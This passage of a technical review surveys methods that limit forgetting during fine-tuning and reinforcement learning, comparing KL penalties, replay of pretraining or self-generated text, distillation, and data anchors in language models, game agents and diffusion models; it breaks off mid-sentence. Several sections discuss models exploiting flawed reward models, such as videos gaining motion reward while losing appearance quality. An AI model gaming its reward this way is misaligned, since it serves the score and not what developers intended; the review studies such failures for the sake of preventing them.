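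*Towards Continual Learning* (2026) tested whether a KL penalty reduces forgetting by adding a reverse KL penalty towards the original model while fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on financial and science questions. A weak penalty left forgetting about the same. A stronger one could reduce learning of the new task without restoring old abilities, and the effect differed between tasks. Ouyang and colleagues saw a similar result when they raised β. The penalty opposes the demonstrations on the same responses, so strengthening it mainly cancels the new training. Penalising KL on the new task can therefore be a poor way to reduce forgetting, even when that KL predicts forgetting fairly well.

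### Why on-policy training did not protect InstructGPT

InstructGPT's PPO training was on-policy and used a KL penalty, but without pretraining data it still caused large drops in performance. Lin and colleagues also trained on fresh samples in every round of rejection sampling, and translation and reading comprehension still declined. On-policy training alone is therefore not enough to prevent these declines.

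The type of reward is a likely reason. With a reward of 0 or 1, a policy gains nothing more once it always succeeds. If the original model solves a problem a quarter of the time, the nearest policy that always solves it has a reverse KL of log 4, or about 1.4 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, reinforcement learning without any penalty converges to this nearest policy. A learned reward model gives almost every response a slightly different score, so the policy can nearly always gain by moving further from the original model. If the top-scoring response is 100 tokens long and the original model gave each token a probability of one half, a policy that always gives that response has a KL of 69 nats. At InstructGPT's β, the KL penalty for that policy is only 1.4 points of reward.

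The choice of tests may also matter. Neither Shenfeld and colleagues nor *Retaining by Doing* measured translation or short-answer reading comprehension, where InstructGPT's losses were largest. Both also started from instruction-trained models, so any ability lost during that training doesn't count as forgetting in their results. Their case for doing without an anchor is strongest for short training runs with a reliable checker and much weaker for long runs against a learned reward model, the setting InstructGPT's pretraining data was meant for.

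## Replay experiments in supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning offers a cleaner test of anchors than InstructGPT did, because an experimenter can keep the replay text fixed and change only the loss applied to it. In experiments by Marek and colleagues, a KL penalty toward the model's earlier predictions on old text prevented slightly more forgetting than a next-token loss on that text. When they used text from another model's training data, the next-token loss caused more forgetting than having no anchor, while the KL penalty still reduced forgetting.

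### One text, two targets

Marek and colleagues add a replay loss, multiplied by a weight λ, to the ordinary loss on the new task. The replay loss on old text is either the next-token loss or the forward KL divergence from a saved copy of the model. Switching between them changes the target but not the contexts, a comparison Ouyang and colleagues did not run.

The main test used a model with 205 million parameters, pretrained on 30 billion tokens of general web text. The researchers fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text, repeating the data until the loss on held-out mathematics stopped falling. They measured forgetting by the loss on general text. With plain fine-tuning, the model learned the mathematics well but forgot general text. With LoRA, it learned less mathematics and forgot more general text. The KL penalty led to the least forgetting, and the next-token loss led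 to slightly more.

Training with the next-token loss on real pretraining text directly optimizes the quantity used here to measure forgetting, so it's surprising that the KL penalty did better at all. But each result comes from a single training run, so the small gap between the two is much less certain than the large gap between either of them and plain fine-tuning.

This fits the explanation that a stronger KL penalty failed in InstructGPT because it was applied to customers' prompts. In the mathematics experiment, a KL penalty on general text preserved the model's old predictions while still letting it learn. The choice of contexts therefore seems to matter more than whether the target is human text or a saved model's predictions.

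The KL penalty worked equally well on real pretraining text and on text the saved model had generated. The researchers generated this text by giving the model a marker identifying the corpus and sampling the rest from its unaltered distribution. They also tested self-generated data on a tiny model that learned four tasks in sequence, including adding and sorting digits. Its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed without replay, but replaying examples sampled from a frozen copy before each new task preserved all its earlier skills.

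### Noise in a model's own samples

The next-token loss on self-generated text is noisier than the KL penalty. Suppose a saved model continues a sentence with "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20% of the time, and fine-tuning has not started. The KL divergence and its gradient are both zero. The next-token loss pushes the logit for "yes" up by 0.2 whenever the sampled text contains "yes", and down by 0.8 whenever it contains "no". These pushes cancel over many samples, but a small batch will usually contain slightly too many of one answer, so the optimiser changes the weights even though the model still matches the saved one.

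*On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a report by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes this problem in a much larger model. The company had Qwen3-32B answer prompts from Tulu 3, a public chat dataset, and then trained it on its own answers. The model's score on IF-eval, a test of following explicit instructions, fell at every practical learning rate.

The report suggests that random differences between batches move the model away from its starting point. The stored answers then no longer match what the model would now write, so training becomes off-policy and errors build up. Lowering the learning rate over time could stop the decline, but the score did not recover before the rate reached zero. Self-generated replay with a next-token loss can therefore cause some damage itself.

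### Text from outside the model's training data

Developers who fine-tune an open-weight model usually can't get its pretraining data. Marek and colleagues tested two substitutes on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta. The first was text from the published training data of another model, OLMo 3. The second was text that Llama generated when given only a start-of-document marker, with no chat formatting. Even though Llama had been instruction-tuned, this text resembled pretraining data and included the title of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code.

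The new task was writing Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and the training set had about 200,000 examples. The researchers measured forgetting by average accuracy on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. Plain fine-tuning lowered this accuracy. The KL penalty prevented nearly all of the drop with either kind of text, while the next-token loss on the OLMo text lowered accuracy more than plain fine-tuning did.

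Marek and colleagues suggest that the next-token loss forced Llama to learn a new distribution, the OLMo text, as well as Verilog. A KL penalty on that text only requires Llama's predictions to stay the same. Self-generated text has no new distribution to learn, so they attribute the KL penalty's advantage in that case to small batches and the noisier gradient of the next-token loss.

This is the paper's only experiment on a model with a billion parameters or more, and its benchmarks don't test whether the model still behaves well as a chatbot. The replay text looked like web documents, so it did little to directly preserve how Llama answers users. A developer who wants to keep that behaviour would probably need replay text in chat form.

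In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ding and Wang (2025) tried chat-style replay on Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They gave the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and it generated the user's message. They collected 100,000 of these messages and added answers. They then fine-tuned on a mix of 17% medical questions and 83% replay, using the ordinary next-token loss for both.

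The original model averaged 39.0 on four general benchmarks. With eight public chat datasets as replay, the average after fine-tuning ranged from 35.9 to 38.8. Much of the loss came from hard mathematics problems, where scores fell from 23.3 to as low as 15.4. Replay with the model's own prompts and one unfiltered answer to each gave an average of 38.8. Choosing the best of nine answers from three models, including GPT-4, raised the average to 39.2.

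These results agree with the Llama experiment in that a poor choice of outside text can lead to lower scores. But replaying the best public dataset gave the same score as replaying the model's own unfiltered answers, so outside text isn't always harmful. Ding and Wang report no run without replay, so we can't tell whether the weaker datasets caused forgetting or failed to prevent it. The version that scored 39.2 learned partly from other models, so its small gain may come from new learning.

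### Reference answers or the model's own

The source of replayed answers can matter even when the prompts come from the original tasks. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained chat models on eight tasks in sequence, including summarising meetings, completing Python code and simplifying German news. Ordinary replay mixed old prompts and their reference answers into the new training data. The alternative method had the latest model answer old prompts and kept the highest-scoring answers.

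The table shows the average change in each earlier task's score from when the model learned it to the end of the sequence. The replay budget was 1% of the new data, or 50 examples for every 5,000 new ones. By the eighth task, this left about seven examples for each earlier task.

| Model | No replay | Reference answers | Model's own best answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −13.93 | −4.27 | −2.29 |
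| Qwen3-8B | −10.85 | −3.37 | −1.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −17.07 | −5.36 | −2.89 |

Even seven reference answers per task prevented more than two thirds of the forgetting, and the models' own answers prevented nearly half of the rest. With a 10% budget, the change for Qwen2.5 was only −0.65.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the model's own distribution, and not from the quality of the answers alone. But in their control experiment, replaying the model's own low-scoring answers caused more forgetting than replaying reference answers. They argue that low-scoring answers tend to have low probability under the model, but quality clearly matters too. Their filter also favours prompts that the model already answers well, so the two kinds of replay may differ in their prompts as well as their answers.

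### Mixing in chat data or distilling from the old model

Thinking Machines tested a KL penalty on the model's current answers. The company wanted an assistant that knew its internal documents, so it trained Qwen3-8B on them. To preserve the model's chat skills, it mixed in self-generated replay, using a next-token loss on Tulu 3 prompts with answers that Qwen3-8B had written before the training started.

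After training on the documents, the company ran a separate distillation stage on Tulu 3 prompts, with no company documents. The fine-tuned model answered each prompt, and the original Qwen3-8B assigned a probability to every token in the answer. Training then reduced the reverse KL between the two models.

| Training | Questions about company documents | IF-eval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
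| Documents only | 43% | 45% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| 70% documents, 30% chat, then distillation | 41% | 83% |

Mixing in chat data prevented most of the drop in instruction following, but the model knew somewhat less about the company. No mixture kept the original IF-eval score. Distillation then recovered four of the six lost IF-eval points, and the knowledge score rose too. The model saw no more documents at this stage, so it could not have learned new facts about the company, and it may just have become better at answering questions.

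Both methods used the same old model as the target and the same source of prompts. However, distillation added training after the documents, while the chat data was mixed with the documents and took up part of the same training. Thinking Machines also reports no score for distillation after training on documents alone. The experiment shows that distilling from a saved model can restore behaviour that replay failed to keep, but it doesn't show which method works better with equal amounts of training.

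Answers from Qwen3-8B itself preserved chat skills better than answers from Qwen3-32B, a larger and stronger model in the same family. This supports the explanation that unfamiliar text can cause forgetting.

Distillation does not always protect old abilities. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use a model as its own teacher so that it learns new skills on-policy from demonstrations. When Chen and colleagues ran this method on Qwen2.5-7B, earlier tasks lost only 1.00 point on average, less than with either kind of replay. But the final average score was 61.2, compared with 65.5 for replay with the model's own answers, and the model did badly at summarising meetings. *Denser ≠ Better* tested another form of self-distillation and found that it sped up learning the new task but did not prevent forgetting.

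The purpose of the distillation probably explains much of the difference. Thinking Machines distilled from a frozen old model on general chat prompts to recover old behaviour. The self-distillation methods use the model's samples to learn something new, which may keep the changes small but does not directly protect behaviour outside the new task.

### How little pretraining text is enough

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, found that replay could make up as little as 1% of the fine-tuning data and still prevent most forgetting. They trained models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on general web text, then fine-tuned them on 12 kinds of text, including emails, legal documents and mathematics. Replay made up between 0% and 5% of the data. The 1,500 resulting runs fit this formula closely:

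loss after = loss before + A · D^β / ( (1 + B·p) · N )^α + E

Both losses are next-token losses on general text. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, and p is the share of replay. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. A model forgets more if it is smaller or has more new text to learn. Replay reduces forgetting as much as making the model 1 + B·p times as large would.

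B varies widely between domains, so 1% replay does not have the same effect in all of them. The table applies the published constants to the smallest model with 30 million fine-tuning tokens. It leaves out E, which replay does not affect.

| Fine-tuning text | B | Forgetting with no replay, in nats per token | Forgetting with 1% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 9,135 | about 1.8 | about 0.06 |
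| Scientific papers | 544 | about 0.6 | about 0.16 |
| Wikipedia | 287 | about 0.12 | about 0.06 |

Replay removes nearly all the forgetting caused by the mathematics problems, which look least like general web text. It removes only half the forgetting caused by Wikipedia, but Wikipedia caused much less forgetting to begin with.

E adds about 0.05 nats in every domain. Bethune and colleagues think this comes from the learning rate. Pretraining ends with a very low rate, and fine-tuning raises it again, which undoes some of the benefit of that final stage. They expect the same small increase even when a model trains only on pretraining text. As with the Qwen model trained on its own answers, more training on familiar text can make a model slightly worse.

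The amount of replay text can also be small in absolute terms. In one run, the model had trained on only about 600,000 replay tokens when its loss on the new text was lowest. When the researchers limited the amount of distinct replay text, a small pool worked well for short runs, but long runs repeated it so often that the model overfitted to it and forgot more of the general text.

The 1% figure may not generalize. Bethune and colleagues stopped each run when the loss on new text was lowest and measured forgetting by average loss on general text, which can hide that a model has lost a rare ability. Thinking Machines needed at least 30% chat data to preserve most instruction following.

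Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical reason why a small share of replay data can help in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*. They study a one-layer transformer that learns facts about people. In their analysis, regularisation only changes how fast the model approaches its final state, so the model still forgets in the end, while replay changes the final state itself. This result can't apply to every penalty, because a KL penalty towards a saved model does change the best policy, as the formula with exp(r/β) shows. But the result explains why slower learning alone may only postpone forgetting.

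Wang and colleagues also propose choosing replay text by its overlap with the new material. Their method selects influential snippets of the new text and has the old model continue them, to produce text containing what it learned earlier about the same names and relations. This focuses replay on the knowledge the new training is most likely to overwrite.

### Limits from capacity and learning rate

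Replay can't prevent forgetting if the model has no room for new information. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a transformer stores 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 6 million parameters would hold at most about 3 megabytes.

Two models of the same size, one pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, were fine-tuned on Spanish text with a KL penalty on self-generated text. The first model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The second had almost no spare capacity, so every improvement in Spanish made its English worse.

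Changing the KL penalty's strength did not solve the problem. With a weak penalty, every model reached the target loss on Spanish but forgot a lot of English. With a strong one, the small or heavily trained models never reached the target, even after 100 passes through the data. Among models with the same pretraining loss, larger ones forgot less, though adding replay reduced forgetting more than adding parameters did.

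This limit may matter for small commercial models. Developers train some of them on as many as 60,000 tokens per parameter because small models are cheap to run. But most of the paper's experiments used models with at most 46 million parameters, and the researchers did not measure stored information directly.

Lowering the learning rate also reduced forgetting, with or without replay. Below a certain point, though, halving the rate doubled the number of training steps without further reducing forgetting. With replay, training at a high rate reached the target loss much sooner without much forgetting.

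### When replay improves the new task

A KL penalty limits forgetting by limiting how much the model changes. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can also make a model better at the new task. They trained models with 150 million parameters on 4 billion tokens, of which only 4 million distinct tokens came from the target domain. When they added general web text to the final stage, they shortened the first stage by the same amount, so the gains did not come from extra training.

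They report the results as data efficiency. A value of 1.87 means that the same training without replay would need 1.87 times as much target data to reach the same loss. In mid-training, the target data comes at the end of pretraining, under a single learning-rate schedule.

| Target domain | Gain in fine-tuning | Gain in mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 1.87× | 2.06× |
| Mathematics | 1.49× | 1.85× |
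| Code | 1.09× | 1.53× |

Replay also helped models with 8 billion parameters. Kotha and Liang fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on demonstrations of people using websites. Accuracy was 32.86% without replay. Mixing in general instruction data improved it by up to 4.5%, and worked better than mixing in demonstrations from another web-browsing dataset. Kotha and Liang also trained Llama 3.1 8B on 200 million tokens of Basque. Replaying general text improved its accuracy on Basque commonsense questions by up to 2%.

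Kotha and Liang suggest two reasons why replay helps. First, the loss jumps at the start of fine-tuning, when the data suddenly changes, and replay makes the change less abrupt. Second, replay may reduce overfitting. In a simple regression model with 400 inputs and fewer than 400 new examples, ordinary fitting learned the noise in the examples, and adding old data greatly reduced the error. A standard penalty on large weights reduced the error even more, but in the language models the equivalent penalty, weight decay, helped much less than replay.

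These results suggest that replay does more than limit how much fine-tuning changes the model. In the same experiments, replay also reduced the loss on general text, so the models became better at the new task and forgot less. Penalising divergence on the new task's own responses can't easily do both. Bethune and colleagues saw a weaker effect. A little replay lowered the loss on held-out emails when fine-tuning data was scarce, but too much raised it.

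The benefit of replay depends on the new material being rare. When Kotha and Liang moved 75% of the target data into the first stage, replay at the end no longer helped and sometimes made the target loss worse. Their 8B experiments used substitute text with an ordinary next-token loss, the combination that increased forgetting in Marek and colleagues' Verilog test. Kotha and Liang measured the new skill in those experiments, so a gain doesn't rule out worse performance on other skills.

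### What replay cannot add later

The order in which a model learns things also affects what it keeps. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) trained models in three stages: general pretraining, training on a target skill, and fine-tuning on something else. In some runs they mixed part of the target data into pretraining. They then measured how much of the target skill survived the last stage.

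In one test, pretrained models were trained on music, the target domain, and then on chemistry. Models that had seen some of the music data in pretraining were no better at music right after the music training than models that had not, but they forgot less of it after the chemistry training.

Early exposure helped even when every model saw each music example exactly once. Saving all the music examples for the second stage gave the best immediate result, but moving some of them into pretraining improved retention after the chemistry stage.

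Feng and colleagues also tried replay by making general text 1% of the second-stage data. Replay improved retention further when combined with early exposure, but was not a substitute for it. At 1 billion parameters, replay had a weaker effect on retaining the target skill but still helped preserve general abilities.

Feng and colleagues explain this with a two-layer linear network in which a feature's strength is the product of two weights, a · b. The gradient for a is proportional to b, and the gradient for b is proportional to a. If both weights are zero after pretraining, both gradients are zero too, so later training can't create the feature. The network has to learn the new skill by changing features that other tasks also use, and the next round of fine-tuning overwrites those changes. Including a little of the target data in pretraining creates a separate feature, which later tasks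 don't change. In a real network the weights are rarely exactly zero, so the effect would be weaker.

Including a new domain's data in pretraining also improves performance on that domain, and replay during fine-tuning doesn't make up for leaving it out. In a test with 300 million tokens of written music, mixing 10% general text into fine-tuning lowered the loss on held-out music. A model pretrained on data that included the music had an even lower loss without replay.

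These results limit what any anchor can do for a developer who starts from a finished model, because replay and KL penalties can preserve what the model has learned but can't change how it learned it. Feng and colleagues did not test whether replaying the target data itself during the last stage would close the gap.

### What carries over to reinforcement learning

The findings about replay text probably carry over to reinforcement learning. The replay term is a separate loss on separate text, so for any given weights its gradient is the same whether the rest of the update comes from written examples or from rewards. A developer using PPO-ptx without the original pretraining data therefore has good reason to try a KL penalty to the starting model on substitute text instead of a next-token loss. Unlike the next-token loss, the KL penalty would require a second model in memory.

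The replay amounts recommended for supervised fine-tuning don't carry over to reinforcement learning. A 1% share means one replay token for every 99 tokens of supervised text, but there is no equivalent ratio between replay text and rewards. Supervised runs can also stop when the loss on held-out examples is lowest, whereas reinforcement learning may continue as long as the reward rises. InstructGPT's reading comprehension scores kept falling during longer training even with pretraining data, so a long run may need more replay data, drawn from a larger pool to avoid overfitting.

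Replay may help the new task less in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. Much of the benefit seems to come from preventing overfitting to a small, fixed set of examples, whereas reinforcement learning generates new responses throughout training. On-policy training also tends to cause less forgetting, so there is less for replay to prevent.

Lack of capacity is probably a smaller problem, because rewards carry little information. A reward of 0 or 1 gives at most one bit per response, so a run as long as InstructGPT's, with 256,000 responses, would supply at most 256,000 bits. By the estimate above, a model with 1.3 billion parameters can store at least 2.6 billion bits. Even a nearly full model could probably store the extra information without forgetting much, although a learned reward model gives finer scores, which carry somewhat more information.

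Supervised experiments can't show whether replay prevents reward exploitation, because the model is trained on written responses to the new prompts and has no flawed score to exploit. Good results from replay in this setting are therefore no reason to remove the KL penalty on prompts where a reward model scores the responses.

Thinking Machines' distillation stage is the easiest of these methods to combine with reinforcement learning because it already runs on the same code. It uses the negative reverse KL at each token as the advantage and needs no reward model. A developer could run it on general chat prompts between rounds of reward training, or mix both kinds of prompt in one batch. The company suggests alternating between learning new material and recovering old behaviour, but leaves combining the distillation signal with ordinary rewards to future work.

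## Experiments with game-playing agents and image generators

The best situations in which to apply an anchor penalty depend on whether the new training visits those where the old skills matter. In a study of two video games and a simulated robot, penalties on old situations worked best when the agent took a long time to reach those situations again. Penalties on the agent's own experience worked best when the agent started as a rough copy of an expert at the whole game. In image and video generators, a data anchor can replace the reference model, and in the main comparison people preferred its results to those of a KL penalty.

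Game-playing agents and image generators allow cleaner experiments than language models do. Researchers can train an agent on the later rooms of a game, have it play from the first room, and test it in each room separately, whereas nobody can list all the situations a language model has learned to handle. With image generators, developers can run reinforcement learning without a reference model in memory and ask people to compare the pictures side by side.

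### Old states and the agent's own states

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, compared plain fine-tuning with four ways of preserving earlier skills:

- Behavioural cloning collects states (situations in the game) from pretraining, records the old policy's action probabilities in each one, and penalises divergence from them.
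- Kickstarting penalises the same divergence, but in the states that the agent reaches during the new training.
- Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the old task.
- Episodic memory keeps old experience, including its rewards, among the examples the agent learns from. It works only with algorithms that can learn from stored experience, which rules out PPO.

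The first two have almost the same formula:

behavioural cloning loss = E_(old states s)[ KL( π_old(·|s) || π(·|s) ) ]

kickstarting loss = E_(the agent's own states s)[ KL( π_old(·|s) || π(·|s) ) ]

Behavioural cloning and kickstarting use the same target and the same direction of divergence, and differ only in the contexts. In language-model terms, behavioural cloning is replay distillation and kickstarting is a checkpoint anchor, although the usual KL penalty uses the opposite direction of divergence.

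Behavioural cloning on old states has precedents in continual reinforcement learning. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick et al., 2019) introduced one of them, CLEAR, which replays old experience and penalises departures from the outputs stored with that experience.

Wołczyk and colleagues measured only how well the agent did on the new task. They were not trying to preserve its broader behaviour, so forgetting counted as a problem only when the new task required the old skill.

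### Two ways to lose a skill

Game-playing agents can forget skills during fine-tuning in two ways. In both, the agent must pass through nearby states before it can reach distant ones, and its skill in the distant states decays while it learns to act in the nearby ones.

In a state coverage gap, the old policy is good in the distant states but was not trained in the nearby ones. For example, a robot that can pick up and place objects gets a new task in which it must first open a drawer. While it practises on the drawer, it forgets how to handle objects. A penalty on the robot's own early states would make it copy the old policy at the drawer, where that policy was never trained, and would not preserve its ability to pick up objects. This pattern therefore needs an anchor on old states.

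In an imperfect cloning gap, the old policy is a slightly flawed copy of an expert that does well everywhere. If the copy makes a fatal mistake once in every 1,000 moves, it survives a 3,000-move level only about 5% of the time, so it rarely reaches what comes after. While training corrects its mistakes early in the game, the skills it needs later decay. In this case, the old policy's choices are sensible in the states the agent visits, so an anchor on those states can work.

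One of the paper's toy examples has only two weights, which makes the forgetting easy to follow. An agent walks right to fetch an apple, then left to bring it home. It observes o = −c on the way out and o = c on the way back, and moves right with probability σ(w·o + b). It starts with weights trained only for the walk home. On the way out, training rewards moving right, so a step of size η changes w by −ηc and b by η. The resulting change in w·o + b is

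- on the way out: η(1 + c²)
- on the way back: η(1 − c²)

At c = 0.1 the two changes are almost equal, so as the agent learns to fetch the apple, it also learns to walk away from home. In the experiments, forgetting was indeed worse for small c. It was also worse when the apple was further away, because the agent then rarely reached the second half of the task early in training.

An anchor on the walk home would hold w·c + b fixed. The agent could still lower w and raise b together, so that it goes right on the way out and its walk home stays unchanged. The same anchor on the way out would oppose the change the agent needs.

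### Which anchor won where

The main experiments used three settings. In NetHack, a dungeon game that generates new levels for every run, the old policy had learned to imitate 115 billion moves by AutoAscend, the best-performing bot. The policy scored about 5,200 points and rarely left the first level, so this is a case of imperfect cloning. The other two have a state coverage gap. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent was pretrained on Room 7 and the rooms after it, then had to play from Room 1. In the third setting, a simulated robot had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a peg and push an object around a wall, but its old policy had learned only the last two stages.

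| Setting | Behavioural cloning | Kickstarting | Weight penalty | No anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetHack, average score | 7,610 | 10,588 | 3,976 | 647 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Best | Failed | Learned faster than with no anchor | Lost much of its skill in Room 7 |
| Robot | Best: finished all four stages 80% of the time | Failed | Third, behind episodic memory | About the same as training from scratch |

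Without an anchor, the NetHack agent ended far below its starting score and below the 776 points of an agent trained from scratch. This was much worse than any of the losses reported for language models.

The robot experiments also tested the explanation. When the familiar stages came first, plain fine-tuning did about as well as the anchored methods. When the researchers put more new stages before the familiar ones, plain fine-tuning lost the benefit of pretraining. On a scale where 0 means learning no faster than from scratch, its score for pushing an object around a wall fell from 0.18 with one new stage to zero with four, while behavioural cloning stayed between 0.93 and 0.98. The estimates for plain fine-tuning are imprecise, but the difference between the methods is much larger than the uncertainty. Storing as few as 100 states preserved most of the robot's final performance, though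 its old skills dropped further at first.

The NetHack result is weaker evidence about contexts, because the two methods also weighted their penalties differently. Behavioural cloning used states from the bot's games and a constant penalty weight of 2. Kickstarting began with a weight of 0.5, which shrank by 0.002% per training step, halving about every 35,000 steps. A shrinking penalty lets the agent improve on a flawed starting policy, which may explain part of kickstarting's lead.

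Kickstarting also did worse on a rare skill. NetHack contains a puzzle level, Sokoban, which gives no immediate reward but unlocks useful equipment. The researchers saved 200 games at the point where the bot entered this level and had each agent continue from there. The kickstarted agent struggled to maintain the skill because its own early games never reached the puzzle, while behavioural cloning kept training the agent on it. An agent can therefore score higher overall and still lose an ability that the new training seldom exercises.

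InstructGPT's training resembles both patterns. Customers' prompts are like the nearby states, and translation is like a distant room that training never reaches. PPO-ptx has an anchor for each. Wołczyk and colleagues saw advantages in both kinds of anchor but left combining them to future work.

### The denoising loss as a data anchor

Most image and video generators are diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. Developers take a real image, mix in random noise ε to get a noisy image x_t, and train a network ε_θ to predict the noise. The index t sets how much noise is added. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time.

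Both anchors then become squared errors:

data anchor = E[ ‖ε_θ(x_t) − ε‖² ], where x_t is a real image with noise added

checkpoint anchor = E[ ‖ε_θ(x_t) − ε_ref(x_t)‖² ], where x_t is a half-finished image from the current model

For a diffusion model, the data anchor is the ordinary training loss, called the denoising loss. *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) shows that this loss equals a forward KL divergence, up to a constant, when each noise level is given the right weight. The divergence is from the process that adds noise to real images to the model's process of removing it. The denoising loss therefore anchors a diffusion model in the same way that the next-token loss on pretraining text anchors a language model. Developers usually drop the weights, so in practice the loss only approximates the KL divergence.

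Ye and colleagues blame the checkpoint anchor for reward exploitation in these models. As the reward pulls the model towards unusual images, the half-finished images become unlike anything the reference model learned from, so its predictions for them are a poor guide. In one run with a heavy KL penalty (β = 0.1), the KL divergence levelled off midway through training, but noisy textures still appeared in later videos. Cohen and colleagues warned about this kind of failure, in which a policy stays close to an imitator where the imitator is unreliable. The run doesn't establish why the textures appeared despite the stable KL.

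In the earlier three-answer example, the nonsense answer C took most of the probability under a data term but almost none under a KL penalty. Ye and colleagues avoid this on paper by replacing the reward r with −exp(−(r − Z)/β), where Z is a constant. Setting the derivative to zero, as before, gives

π(y) = p(y) / ( μ + exp( −(r(y) − Z)/β ) )

Here μ is the multiplier that makes the probabilities sum to 1, and choosing Z = β · log E_p[ exp(r/β) ] makes μ zero. The optimum is then proportional to p(y) · exp(r(y)/β), which is the same as under a KL penalty but with the data distribution in place of the reference model. In the example, A would get a probability of 0.549, B 0.451, and C 0 no matter how high its reward, because the transformed reward cannot exceed zero.

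However, the program that Ye and colleagues ran omits this transformation and uses ordinary rewards, rescaled within each group of samples. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover the algorithm they tested, and any resistance to exploitation must come from something else, possibly the weights that real and generated videos share or short training runs.

### Human votes on the two anchors

Ye and colleagues compared their method, DDRL, with FlowGRPO, which uses a KL penalty to a reference model, and with DanceGRPO, which they ran without one. The video experiments used NVIDIA's 2- and 14-billion-parameter Cosmos2.5 models and rewards from automatic judges of video quality. Fifteen people cast about 9,600 votes on pairs of videos without knowing which method had made each video.

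The image experiment trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw legible text. In the table, DDRL's lead is the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. The video columns are for the 2B model generating video from text. The reward for that model averages visual quality, motion quality and fit to the prompt.

| Training | Video: reward | Video: DDRL's lead | Image: text accuracy | Image: DDRL's lead |
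|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.408 | 22.9 | 0.566 | Not reported |
| DanceGRPO, no KL penalty | 0.715 | 10.5 | 0.846 | 53.0 |
| FlowGRPO, KL penalty | 0.408 | 6.7 | 0.845 | 22.1 |
| DDRL, data anchor | 0.604 | – | 0.823 | – |

DanceGRPO earned the highest video reward, but its videos matched their prompts less closely than the original model's. FlowGRPO's reward did not rise in this setting, so its penalty seems to have blocked learning as well as exploitation of the reward. DDRL led FlowGRPO by 4.2 to 13.0 points in all eight comparisons, which covered two model sizes, two rewards, and generation with and without a starting image.

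Half the voters had co-written the paper, though they voted blind. DDRL also trained on real videos from the high-quality collection used to fine-tune the model, and the test prompts resembled that collection. DDRL's lead may partly come from this extra supervised training, which the other methods did not get. However, Ye and colleagues spent over 15% of their computation on tuning the competing methods, and stopped training early to limit exploitation by those methods.

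The image experiment is the better test of the two anchors because DDRL's anchor data came from the original model rather than from real images, so both anchors pulled towards the same model. People still preferred DDRL by 22.1 points at similar text accuracy. FlowGRPO tended to produce simplified images with large, central lettering. On ImageReward, a separate automatic score, DDRL stayed level with the original model (1.14 against 1.13), while FlowGRPO fell to 1.03.

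Self-generated replay therefore did better than a penalty on the model's own samples in this test. But the researchers generated the replay images with guidance, a setting that makes images follow their prompts more closely. Guided images come from a narrower distribution than the unguided model's, and training on them may have directly improved the model's output.

These experiments compared data regularisation with only one KL method. A survey, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), says they show that data regularisation is critical for preventing reward exploitation in large-scale training, but that conclusion is too strong. In *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), a KL penalty with adaptive strength also reduced exploitation while rewards stayed high. *iADD* (2026) found that a KL penalty made training more robust to exploitation, although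 its own method without one reached a better balance of reward and diversity.

Ye and colleagues also noticed that the denoising loss can serve as a warning, because a model's outputs were mostly exploiting the reward when the loss had risen by more than 10%. Developers could monitor this loss even if they train with a different anchor.

### Replacing the reference policy in SHIFT

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT*, also use the data distribution in place of the usual reference model. After supervised fine-tuning, models that turn a still image into a video often produce videos with barely any motion, and they wanted to fix this. Their rewards come from networks trained to tell real motion from generated motion.

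They start from the target p_data(x) · exp(r(x)/β), which favours high-reward videos within the real data. Nobody can sample from this target directly, so they approximate it with two terms:

loss = A · ‖ε_θ(x̃_t) − ε̃‖² + ‖ε_θ(x_t) − ε‖²

The first term trains the model on its own videos x̃, weighted by their advantage A, or how much their reward exceeds the average. The second term is the data anchor on real videos. The target assigns no probability to videos outside the real data, but the approximation loses this useful property because its first term can reward the model for making such videos.

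On a 1.2B model, SHIFT scored 84.69 for overall quality on a standard benchmark and FlowGRPO scored 84.63, compared with 84.41 for the original model. SHIFT needed about an eighth of FlowGRPO's training time, mainly because it avoids recomputing every denoising step. The comparison provides little evidence about which anchor preserves more.

Using the data anchor alone, as in supervised fine-tuning on the real videos, lowered the benchmark's motion score from 85.89 to 76.09. Training on real data did not preserve the model's earlier behaviour here, even though real videos contain plenty of motion. In the full method, the reward had to counteract this effect.

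The anchor also failed to stop exploitation by itself. With a single motion reward and the data anchor, the motion score rose to 91.01, but appearance fell from 83.68 to 81.62. A measure of distance from real videos rose from 396 to 503. Two additions helped:

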